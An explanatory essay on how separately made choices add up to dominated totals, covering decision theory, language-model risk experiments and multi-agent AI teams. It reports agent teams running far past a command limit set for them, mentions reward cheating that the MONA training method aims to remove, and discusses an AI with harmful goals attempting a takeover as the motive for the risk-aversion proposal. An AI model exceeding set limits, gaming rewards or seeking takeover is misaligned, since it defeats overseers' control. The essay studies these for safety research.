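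A critic in the online discussion of Thornley's essay replies with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving between any two possible worlds. If it would pay to move from the first to the second, and from the second to the third, then it must demand payment to return to the first. Otherwise, someone could profit by repeatedly moving it through all three. Thornley accepts the proof but replies that it rules out only circular preferences, which is much weaker than showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. The critic acknowledges that the theorem assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every pair.

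By the end, the two agree about the mathematics but still disagree about whether earlier writers made an error or just left an assumption out of a summary. Either way, anyone who uses these theorems to predict what an agent will do needs a separate reason to think its preferences are complete.

People also dispute the axiom of *independence*. It requires that someone who prefers one gamble to another also prefers a given chance of the first to the same chance of the second, if she otherwise gets the same thing in both cases. Yudkowsky defends it with a version of the Allais paradox, in which most people violate the axiom. They prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, but with a coin toss beforehand that leaves the person with nothing half the time.

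Suppose a switch is set to a sure $1 million. Before the toss, someone pays a penny to set it to a 90% chance of $5 million. If the toss goes her way, she pays another penny to set it back, so she has spent two cents to leave the switch where it started.

She loses both pennies only if she plans badly. If she foresees that she will switch back, she has no reason to pay the first penny, but she then keeps the gamble she liked less at the start. If she is resolute, she pays the first penny, refuses to pay the second and gets the gamble she wanted. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues more generally that people can give up the axiom without becoming irrational or exploitable, and that the agents most stable under reflection may be ones that violate it.

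### What the chooser wants

Alice's trades are a mistake only if she wants fruit. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, shows that such assumptions are needed because any behavior maximizes some utility function. For any agent, we can define a function that gives it 1 point whenever it does what it would in fact do, and 0 otherwise. The agent maximizes this function however it behaves. Under this function, Alice gets a point for each trade she made, so her trades were optimal.

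Shah is replying to the argument that a very intelligent AI system must pursue goals in the world, because otherwise it would choose dominated strategies. If every possible pattern of behavior maximizes some utility function, coherence alone can't rule any out. The hospital argument avoids this problem because it starts from what Robert wants.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but objects that his construction doesn't help us understand an agent, because any agent that can usefully be described as a maximizer will seem to be pursuing goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also leaves Shah's logic unchallenged. She argues that a system that cares about outcomes loses by its own standards when its preferences conflict, which gives it a reason to make them more consistent and so pushes it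 toward pursuing goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* cautions that this pressure may be weak and affects only systems that already have preferences.

Training could create this pressure even though logic does not, because a system rewarded for its final results will score badly when it trades in circles. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will…* agrees that developers may find it easier to reward results than conduct. A trading firm, for example, can see its profits every day but may wait a long time for a court to decide whether a trade was legal. But the essay argues that developers can also train systems to care about how they act, or to consider only part of the world. Chess programs that consider only legal moves never try to hack their way out of a game, yet they play far better than any human.

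The essay also describes MONA, a training method in which developers bracket narrowly on purpose. They reward each step for its immediate result and for an overseer's opinion of the action, but not for the rewards it leads to later. This removes the incentive to plan several steps ahead in order to cheat the reward. It also means the system learns to combine its steps well only if the overseer's opinions encourage it to.

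Training can therefore remove a dominated total only if the reward reflects the total. A system scored separately on each decision, like an administrator whose board reviews each year on its own, can earn the best possible score every time and still produce a dominated combination.

### Whether a sequence can be irrational

The philosopher Brian Hedden rejects the idea that a person must be consistent over time. In *Time-slice rationality*, he argues that, as far as rationality is concerned, a person's relationship to her past and future selves is much like her relationship to other people. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* describes the view as holding that every fundamental requirement of rationality concerns how someone ought to be at a single time. Lenman, in *Reasons without Humans*, quotes a claim from Hedden's book that a person should treat her beliefs about her own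 attitudes at other times as she treats her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

On this view, every choice in a bad sequence can be rational. Suppose a new administrator replaces Robert in the second year and values children's lives more highly than he did. The hospital still saves one patient fewer than it could have, but both administrators have acted sensibly by their own values. Hedden would say the same if Robert had stayed and his values had changed between the two years.

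DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* applies Hedden's view to sure losses. The later self chooses only the later action, not the whole sequence, so the better total was not available to her. The earlier self may still be at fault. If she can bind her later self to a better choice, she should, and if she foresees a bad choice later, she can refuse the offer that leads to it. But intending to do something doesn't bind her later self, any more than announcing a social norm obliges other people to follow it.

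One objection to Hedden's view is that people often act on earlier intentions, and it is sensible for them to do so. DiGiovanni replies that in most such cases the person has learned nothing relevant in the meantime, so she has the same reasons to act as before. Hedden's view therefore makes the most difference when someone's evidence or values change. It also matters when her values leave options unranked. If Robert had a settled view of how many older patients count for as much as one child, he would not have made both choices. If he had no such view, each choice was permissible when he made it, and Hedden's account gives no grounds for criticizing him.

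None of this justifies choosing A with D in the 1981 problem, because one person makes both choices on one sheet of paper. Rabin and Weizsäcker make a similar point about a defense based on a theory by Botond Kőszegi and Rabin, in which people care about good and bad news as well as about what they can eventually buy. Under that theory, someone who learns the results of her gambles at different times may have a good reason to evaluate them separately. But participants in the bracketing experiments learned both results together, so they got no separate news about each gamble.

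### Whether the preferences or the bracketing are at fault

A dominated total shows that something went wrong, but the cause could be the person's preferences or the way she divides up her decisions. The square-root chooser who took a sure $26 and then flipped a coin for $300 or $400 obeyed every axiom of expected utility in each decision, so her loss is not evidence that her preferences violate them. Rabin and Weizsäcker credit the economist Peter Wakker with observing that following the axioms in each separate choice does not guarantee the kind of rationality people associate with expected utility.

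She could avoid such losses by changing either her bracketing or her preferences. If she applies her present preferences to the total, she will never choose a dominated one, however cautious or bold she is. If she keeps deciding separately and maximizing expected utility, she needs CARA preferences, or risk neutrality if the gambles are correlated. She would then be changing what she wants to suit how she happens to divide her decisions. That is a good reason to blame the bracketing, and Rabin and Weizsäcker call such narrowly bracketed choices errors.

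The two are harder to separate when researchers have to infer someone's preferences from her choices. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that the evidence that people care about changes in wealth rather than final wealth comes from choices people considered one at a time. They also note that estimates of *relative risk aversion*, a standard measure of how much someone dislikes risks in proportion to her wealth, can change by several orders of magnitude depending on the definition of wealth. Researchers have used everything from an hour's earnings in an experiment to a lifetime's wealth.

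For example, suppose someone with $10,000 in savings finds a coin flip for $0 or $100 exactly as good as a sure $25. If she ignores her savings, her relative risk aversion is 0.5, the same as the square-root chooser's. If she takes them into account, it has to be about 245. Someone that risk-averse about her total wealth would turn down an even chance of losing $30 or winning any amount, however large. Hardly anyone would do that, so it is much more likely that she ignored her savings.

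## Language models facing separate and concurrent gambles

Researchers have asked language models, AI systems that generate text in reply to a prompt, many of the classic questions about risk. But no published experiment appears to have given a model both decisions in the 1981 problem and checked whether it chooses A with D. The closest experiments test whether models treat gains differently from losses, or whether their answers in one session agree with their answers in another.

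### One session or two

The people who answered the 1981 problem saw both decisions together, but a model may not. If a user puts both in one prompt, the model can add up the results and compare the four totals. If the user asks about each decision in a separate session, the model has no information about the other decision unless the user supplies it.

Suppose a company asks a model in one session whether to take a sure $240 or a 25% chance of $1,000. In another session, it asks whether to accept a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. If the model is cautious about gains but gambles to avoid losses, the company ends up with the sure $240 and the 75% chance of losing $1,000. The company would have had a better total with the other option in each session. More careful reasoning about the total could not have helped the model in either session, because it knew about only one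 decision.

A risk-neutral model would avoid the dominated outcome even in separate sessions, because it would choose B over A. A model's vulnerability therefore depends on its attitude to risk, which most of the existing experiments measure.

### Older models and human answers

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models questions that psychologists had written for people, running each question 100 times per model. One question comes from the same 1981 article as the problem with four totals. A shopper is buying a jacket for $125 and a calculator for $15, and learns that a branch five minutes' drive away sells the calculator for $10. In a second version, the jacket costs $15 and the calculator costs $125, or $120 at the other branch.

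Both versions offer $5 off a total of $140 for the same drive, so a shopper who considers the whole purchase should answer both the same way. People are more willing to drive when the calculator is cheap, apparently because they compare the saving with the price of the calculator alone.

Another question has two parts. After receiving $1,000, the model chooses between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. After receiving $2,000, it chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the sure gain but gamble on the loss. A third question offers an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, which people usually refuse. The table gives the share of runs in which four of the larger models gave the usual human answer:

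| Model | Drive to save $5 | Sure gain, then gamble on the loss | Refuse the $110 bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

On the shopping question, GPT-4 gave the rational answer in the other 19% of runs. Bini and colleagues coded all of Claude 3 Opus's answers as neither human-like nor rational.

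Three of the four models therefore made the same switch from caution to gambling that leads people to choose A with D. But this is weak evidence that they would choose a dominated total. In each part of the gains and losses question, the two options have the same average, so a risk-neutral model could break the ties this way without lowering its average result. If the two results were added together, both the human answers and the opposite answers would give an even chance of gaining or losing $500 on top of the starting money. To reach a dominated total, a model has to give something up, as people do when they take $240 over a gamble worth $250 on average. The usual answers to the shopping question don't give a dominated total either. A shopper who drives for the cheap calculator but not for the expensive one makes one drive and saves $5, just as she would if she did the reverse. She would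 lose out only if she also refused the drive when it saved her $6 on the expensive one.

The prompt is also a problem. Bini and colleagues put both scenarios in one prompt but told the models to "treat each scenario as completely separate from the other," so a model that didn't combine them was following instructions.

Across six questions about preferences, larger models were about 33 percentage points less likely than smaller ones to give rational answers, and newer models were about 23 points less likely than older ones. Extending either trend to current models would be risky because, although the paper's latest draft is from January 2026, the four models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, and none of the twelve is a reasoning model. The comparison by size is also imperfect because it counts GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, even though GPT-4o is newer and scored higher on a general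 test of knowledge.

When Bini and colleagues told the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, rational answers to the preference questions rose by only 4.3 points. Adding a four-step procedure that included combining each payoff with existing wealth, a form of broader bracketing, brought no further improvement on the three questions they tested. A summary of prospect theory, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes, lowered rational answers to those questions by 29 points.

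### Reasoning models and expected value

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 newer models with 360 Americans on three pairs of gambles, each in a version with gains and a version with losses. One pair offered a sure $3,500 or an 80% chance of $5,000.

The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step, behaved much like someone who always picks the option with the higher average payoff. The correlation with that person's choices was between 0.86 and 1 for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were also sensitive to the order of the options. Training in mathematical reasoning seems to explain much of the difference, because versions of the same open model with and without it usually fell into different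 groups.

Reasoning models like these would probably avoid A with D even in separate sessions, because B has a higher average than A. But all the models chose the option with the higher average less often when they saw a record of past payoffs instead of the exact odds. The change was modest for the leading reasoning models and large for most of the open models. Outside experiments, users rarely know the exact odds, so separate sessions may be riskier in practice than these results suggest.

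Ge and colleagues also report that conversational models reacted more strongly than people did to whether a gamble involved gains or losses. That doesn't mean the models are more likely to choose dominated totals, because the measure counts a chooser as consistent if she reverses her choice when gains become losses. Someone who always follows the average does this, since she gambles for the $5,000 gain but accepts the sure loss of $3,500. So does someone who takes the sure gain and gambles on the loss, although that pattern leads to the dominated pair, A with D. A model that takes the sure option both times counts as inconsistent, yet the same habit would lead it to A with C, which is not dominated.

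Other recent experiments found little loss aversion in models. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Qwen3 reasoning models weighted losses about the same as gains. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports weights on losses relative to gains of around 1, ranging from 0.88 for GPT-4o mini to about 1.6 for Llama 4 Maverick, and describes this as far below the human level.

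Some models may choose sure options whether outcomes are framed as gains or losses. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on a standard framing problem. Jev took the sure option in all 500 runs framed as gains and 485 of 500 framed as losses. A model like that would probably choose A with C.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

A model's answers in separate sessions can also conflict when only the form of the question changes. One experiment used 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. In one session, a model chose between a gamble with a likely small prize and one with an unlikely large prize. In two others, it named a selling price for each gamble.

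With the main wording, the choices and prices disagreed 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. When they disagreed, the model usually chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found the same reversal in people in the 1970s.

Models vary their answers from run to run, so some disagreement is inevitable. To allow for this, the experimenter calculated the disagreement that would remain if the answers were paired as favorably as possible. That figure fell only from 34.2% to 27.1%, so more than half of the improvement may reflect steadier answers. The models rarely made mistakes when one gamble dominated the other.

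These reversals could be expensive. Suppose a model chooses an 80% chance of $10 over a 20% chance of $40, but prices the first at $7 and the second at $9. If it starts with the riskier gamble, it may swap it for the safer one, sell that for $7 and then buy back the riskier one for $8.50. It ends up with the gamble it started with and $1.50 less. This assumes the model will buy a gamble for close to its own selling price.

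A person can choose A with D by applying one consistent set of preferences to each decision separately. This model instead ranks the same two gambles in one order when choosing between them and in the opposite order when pricing them. Asking both questions in one session might reveal the conflict, but the model would still have to choose which ranking to follow.

### Learning a bias from descriptions of it

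A model might also choose A with D because it has read that people do. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested whether GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy biases they read about. The researchers described to the models an invented experiment in which people could accept or reject coin tosses that won $6 or lost between $2 and $7. The people were loss averse in one version and leaned toward gambling in the other. The models then decided whether to accept the same tosses.

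After reading about loss-averse people, Qwen weighted losses 1.74 times as heavily as gains. After reading about people who liked to gamble, it gave losses slightly less weight than gains. GPT-4o's loss weights in these two cases were about 1.24 and 1.07, respectively. Changing the number of participants in the invented experiment from 10,583 to 43 made almost no difference.

Real research had a similar effect. GPT-4o's weight on losses was 1.09 without a paper and 1.79 after it read the abstract of Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis, which treats loss aversion as a bias. But in this part of the study, Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models to use only the information provided, so the models may have been answering as the people in the paper would. The invented experiment is better evidence of copying because it did not include that instruction.

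In both cases, the description was in the prompt, so neither result shows that training on such papers gives a model the bias. Discussions of the 1981 problem also usually explain why choosing A with D is a mistake, and a model could just as easily have memorized that explanation. Its answer to the problem with the original numbers would therefore be weak evidence of how it brackets.

Answering several questions together reduced the copying. When GPT-4o responded to all six tosses at once, the invented results changed its answers only for tosses with equal gains and losses, where copying did not lower its expected payoff.

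### A direct test

A better test would use new numbers. For example, the first decision could be between a sure gain of $310 and a 35% chance of gaining $900. The second could be between a sure loss of $585 and a 65% chance of losing $900. Someone who takes the sure gain and gambles on the loss has a 35% chance of gaining $310 and a 65% chance of losing $590. The opposite choices have the same odds but would leave them $5 better off either way.

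Each model would face these decisions under three conditions:

| Condition | What the model sees | What a high rate of dominated choices would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sessions | One decision, with no mention of the other | Its attitude to risk is unsafe when it can't combine decisions |
| One prompt | Both decisions, and a statement that the results will be added | It could combine the decisions but doesn't do so correctly |
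| Combined display | The four totals | It fails to recognize the better total, so bracketing is not the whole problem |

In the separate sessions, researchers can calculate the rate of dominated pairs by multiplying the share of runs in which the model takes the sure gain by the share in which it gambles on the loss. If those shares are 60% and 70%, the rate is 42%. A fourth condition could describe both decisions in every session but ask for only one choice, to test whether dominated pairs occur because each separate session leaves out the other decision.

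A model that always chooses the option with the higher average payoff would pass every condition without combining the decisions. To test such a model, researchers would have to give it a goal for which the total matters. They could tell it that its user values her total winnings at their square root, then offer the two decisions that led the square-root chooser to a dominated total: a sure $26 or a flip for $0 or $100, and a sure $347 or a flip for $300 or $400. The right answer is to accept both flips.

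About 200 runs per condition would usually be enough to tell a 10% rate of dominated choices from a 20% rate. Researchers should vary the order of the options and spread the runs over many sets of numbers, since a model may respond unusually to one set. They should also test current models at low and high reasoning settings, because evidence so far suggests that reasoning makes a large difference.

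## AI agents that divide long tasks into subproblems

An AI *agent* is a system, usually built on a language model, that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers often split a long task between several agents because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a large project may not fit. Splitting the task also lets agents work at the same time, each with the tools and instructions that suit its part.

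The drawback is that no agent sees everything. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, point out that a single agent keeps one record of everything that has happened, while a team has to compress what it knows into messages. An agent with one part of a task may therefore lack the information to compare combined outcomes, whereas the people who answered the 1981 problem had all they needed to compare the four totals.

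More reasoning can't make up for missing facts. Heng (2026) proves in *Global Coherence* that an agent can be sure of acting correctly only if one action is correct in all the situations that look the same to it. In one test, a model had to name the current version of a setting that three teams kept changing. It was right in all 40 tasks when it could see the last change. When Heng hid that change, three versions fitted the record equally well, and the model got between 12 and 17 right, about what guessing would give. Longer reasoning, reviewers and majority votes made no significant difference, but adding one sentence that stated the missing change brought the score back to 40.

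### Leaving a room by the nearest door

Researchers studied this problem long before language models, in *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns from rewards. In the hierarchical version, a programmer divides the task into subtasks and the program learns a policy for each, meaning a rule for what to do in every situation. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, distinguishes two standards for the result:

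- The policies are *recursively optimal* if each is the best for its own subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it.
- They are *hierarchically optimal* if together they earn the highest total reward that the division into subtasks allows.

His example is a robot that must leave one room and reach a goal in the next. Each move costs one point. The room has two doors, and the goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. Suppose the robot starts four moves from the upper door and two from the lower:

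| Exit | Moves to the door | Moves from door to goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower door | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Upper door | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The robot's first subtask is to leave the room, and the lower door is the best way out. Its second is to reach the goal, and it takes the shortest path from there. Both policies are recursively optimal, but the robot takes eight moves to reach a goal it could have reached in six. If only reaching the goal and the number of moves matter, the six-move route dominates the one the robot took.

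The programmer can fix this by giving the first subtask a penalty of two points for using the upper door and six for the lower. The robot then compares 4 + 2 with 2 + 6 and takes the upper door. The penalties work like the internal prices a head office sets for its departments, and they are hard to set for the same reason, since someone has to know how many points the robot will lose in the rest of the task after using each door. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that guesses the penalties, solves the subtasks and corrects the guesses until they are right. But it has to solve all the subtasks repeatedly, which may take as long as solving the undivided problem.

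Dietterich settles for recursive optimality because it lets a program solve a subtask without knowing which larger task the solution will serve. A policy for leaving by the nearest door can be used in many tasks, while penalties of two and six are right for only one goal. Even a hierarchically optimal policy can fall short of the best possible result, because dividing the task rules out some plans.

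### Teams against single agents

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked alone and a program put their answers together. In the others, they talked to one another, reported to a coordinating agent, or did both. Teams and single agents had the same limit on their total number of steps. These are the average scores on four of the sets:

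| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Change in score, worst team to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis suits a team because several agents can look into different sources at once, but the Minecraft tasks have to be done in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although neither of the first two jobs needed its own agent.

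These low scores don't establish that the agents' separate choices added up to a dominated total. Each agent in a team had fewer steps, which could lower the score even if no agent made an incompatible choice. The developer's decision to use a team is easier to criticize. If she cares only about success and computing costs, a single agent dominates a team that succeeds less often and costs more, though the team may still be worth using if she also cares about speed.

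The results may not hold for newer models, since the strongest models compared were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If that pattern holds, better models will make teams less useful on today's tasks, though people will also give those models harder tasks. The 45% threshold is rough, because their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in scores.

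Other researchers are skeptical of teams. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, found failure rates of 41% to 86.7% in seven systems built on older models. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that when agents work with a user, whoever proposes a team bears the burden of proof.

### Incompatible and duplicated work

In coding, it is easier to see what goes wrong because tests can show whether two pieces of work fit together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add one feature to the same program, and the two features affected overlapping code. For example, one agent might change how a program saves images while the other adds a backup step to the saving process. The agents could send each other messages, but each saw only its own assignment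 and worked on its own copy of the code. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and tested both features.

Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four.

A better combined result existed in every task, because the researchers had first written a version in which all the features worked, but the agents may not have been able to find it. The single agent's results suggest that the model could have written a working version in perhaps a third of the tasks where the pair failed. In those tasks the pair's broken program was dominated, unless the user gained something from having two agents finish sooner.

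Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failures closely. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly announced what it was doing and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. Ellis and Freeman saw much the same in people who opened both browser tabs and still invested as though there were only one account. In another 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in the remaining 26% the agents didn't exchange the information they needed.

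Sometimes both agents wrote the same function. If the second copy adds nothing, the combined outcome is dominated, because the agents could have produced the same program with less work. But a second attempt can be worth the extra work if someone compares it with the first to catch mistakes.

Messages between the agents took up as much as 20% of their steps and reduced the number of conflicting edits, but didn't significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. Their edits merged without conflicts, but the program failed.

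Planning at the start looks more promising. When an agent's first message contained a plan, the edits clashed 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% otherwise. The difference appeared at nearly every level of difficulty, but it is only a correlation, and agents may find it easier to begin with a plan when the features are easy to separate.

### Overspending a shared budget

A team of agents can also fail when every step is reasonable but the total is too large. Heng gave five teams of three agents a limit of 20 commands each. In each team, one agent planned, one ran commands and one checked the results. All five teams went over the limit, running between 57 and 72 commands each.

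Heng then showed the agents a live count of the commands used. The median number used fell from 70 to 29, but four of the five teams still exceeded the limit. The agents could see the total, so missing information can't explain this failure. When a program refused every command after the twentieth, no team exceeded the limit, and the teams made about as much progress as before.

The unrestricted teams therefore used roughly three times as many commands with no visible benefit. If only progress and the number of commands matter, their totals were close to dominated, although five runs are too few to compare progress precisely. If the extra commands had produced better work, the teams would still have broken the rule, but their totals would not have been dominated.

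Giving the agents separate quotas worked too. With 14 commands for the agent doing the work and 6 for the checker, no team exceeded the limit, and the average progress score was 0.96 out of 1, compared with 0.87 for the teams that shared an enforced limit. Some of that gain may have come from Heng's removal of a check that the shared-limit teams had to pass. Quotas let each agent decide separately without exceeding the total limit, but they waste commands if one agent needs more than its share and the other needs less.

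### Matches that fit in pairs but not together

Checking each part, or each pair of parts, can miss a mistake that appears only in the whole. Heng tested this with databases that use different labels for the same things. Suppose one agent matches "author" in the first database to "writer" in the second, another matches "writer" to "contributor" in the third, and a third agent matches "contributor" to "author of a paper" in the first. Each match is plausible, but together they imply that "author" and "author of a paper" are the same category, although the first database treats them as different.

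Heng built 40 tasks with conflicts of this kind. *F1* is a standard accuracy score that counts both wrong matches and missing ones:

| Arrangement | Tasks with a hidden conflict | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent sees every database | 0 of 40 | 0.803 |
| Each agent sees one pair | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| Same, with a check of each pair | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| Same, with a check of the whole | 0 of 40 | 0.774 |

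The final check found all nine conflicts, but repairing them reduced accuracy. The program notified every agent involved in a conflict, and each dropped its own match. They removed 47 matches, when one well-chosen removal per conflict would have been enough. Someone who minds missing matches more than contradictions might prefer the unrepaired version, so the repaired version doesn't dominate it. The agent that saw everything did better on both measures on average, but these tasks were small enough for one agent to handle.

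### The cost of seeing the whole

Kim and colleagues also found that a coordinating agent limits the spread of errors. They used an error multiplier to estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, and it was 17.2 for teams whose agents worked alone and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. Teams failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Compared with a single agent, teams had an overhead of 58% when their agents worked alone, 285% with a coordinator, and 515% when agents both had a coordinator and talked to each other.

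A clear line of authority may help and require little effort. Cemri and colleagues raised one system's success rate by 9.4% by ensuring that the agent in charge had the final say.

Sharing all information is rarely practical, but a team may need only some of it. Heng simulated 200 purchasing projects whose rules changed over time. A program that reconsidered which facts to share after every rule change made no mistakes that full sharing would have avoided, and it cost 28% as much. When the program kept sharing the original facts, it approved thousands of invalid purchases or blocked thousands of valid ones, depending on whether it applied the new rules. Finding the smallest sufficient set of facts is NP-hard, like the joint choices in Camara's theorems, but the program came close.

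Making the parts agree can take much more work when each depends on the others. Heng ran an aircraft design problem with ordinary engineering programs. A single pass left the structure sized for an amount of lift that the wings no longer produced. Repeating the calculations until all the parts agreed took about nine times as much work.

### Many copies of one risk-averse agent

Developers can run many copies of the same model, all with roughly the same attitude to risk. If the copies decide separately and one owner receives all the results, the owner is in the same position as a narrow bracketer. For example, two copies that value money at its square root could each make one of the two choices that together left the square-root chooser $21 poorer in every case, and neither choice alone would show the loss.

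Whether copies of an AI system would stay cautious matters for a recent safety proposal. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) argue that developers should train AI systems to be risk averse about the money and computing power under their own control. A system that turned out to have harmful goals would then prefer cooperating for a small but likely payment to attempting a world takeover that was less likely to succeed.

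One objection is that copies of a cautious agent might conclude that they should all gamble. Suppose 100 copies of an agent with square-root utility each choose between a sure $26 and a separate coin flip for $0 or $100, and each cares about the total they all receive. If they all take the sure money, they get $2,600. If they all flip, they get $5,000 on average, and the risk is small compared with the total. Every copy would rather they all gambled, so they might agree to do so. They might even gamble without communicating, if each expects the others to reason as it does.

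Thornley and MacAskill recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which avoids this problem when the gambles are independent. With r = 0.01, a copy values one flip at $37.99 and prefers a sure $40. It values 100 independent flips at $3,799 and prefers a sure $4,000, so considering the other copies doesn't change its choice. CARA also simplifies training, because developers can tell which choice to reward without knowing what else the system owns or whether it counts other copies' money as its own.

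That last question affects whether the copies have a shared total. A copy that cares only about its own money loses nothing by its own standards when the group does badly. Thornley and MacAskill therefore suggest paying every copy separately, which they estimate would cost only about ten cents a day per copy at r = 0.01.

Agents with CARA can still serve their owner badly. If 1,000 copies of an agent each take a sure $40 for her instead of an independent flip for $0 or $100, she gives up $10,000 on average. As with the CARA chooser who turned down fifty favorable flips, the total isn't dominated, but few owners would want it. Thornley and MacAskill propose keeping the system cautious about its own pay and designing that pay so that it takes sensible risks with its user's money, as hedge funds design traders' bonuses.

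Real systems will also only approximate CARA. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to behave like a character with CARA preferences and r = 0.01. On questions in unfamiliar formats, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the CARA choice 90% and 95% of the time on average. But the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question near the point where a CARA agent would be indifferent. The Gemma models' caution about money carried over strongly to computing time but only weakly to lives saved or another person's money. In an earlier experiment, described in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, a smaller model learned caution from small gambles, and this caution carried over only partly to enormous ones.

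If copies of an agent differ in risk aversion, their choices can again add up to a dominated total, because constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) protects separate decisions only if the risk-aversion coefficient r is the same in all of them. Suppose a more cautious copy takes a sure $30 over a coin flip, and a bolder copy turns down a sure $37 for an identical flip. Whichever way the coin lands, the owner ends up with $7 less than if each copy had made the opposite choice.

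As with the bets on heads and tails, CARA does not protect the copies when their gambles depend on the same event, as they easily could if the copies all rely on the same forecast. Suppose 100 copies with r = 0.01 are each offered an even chance of winning $30 or losing $20. Each copy values the bet at about $1.90 and accepts. If one coin toss decides all the bets, the group either wins $3,000 or loses $2,000. A copy that cares about the group's total finds that as bad as a sure loss of about $1,930, so it would much prefer that every copy refuse.
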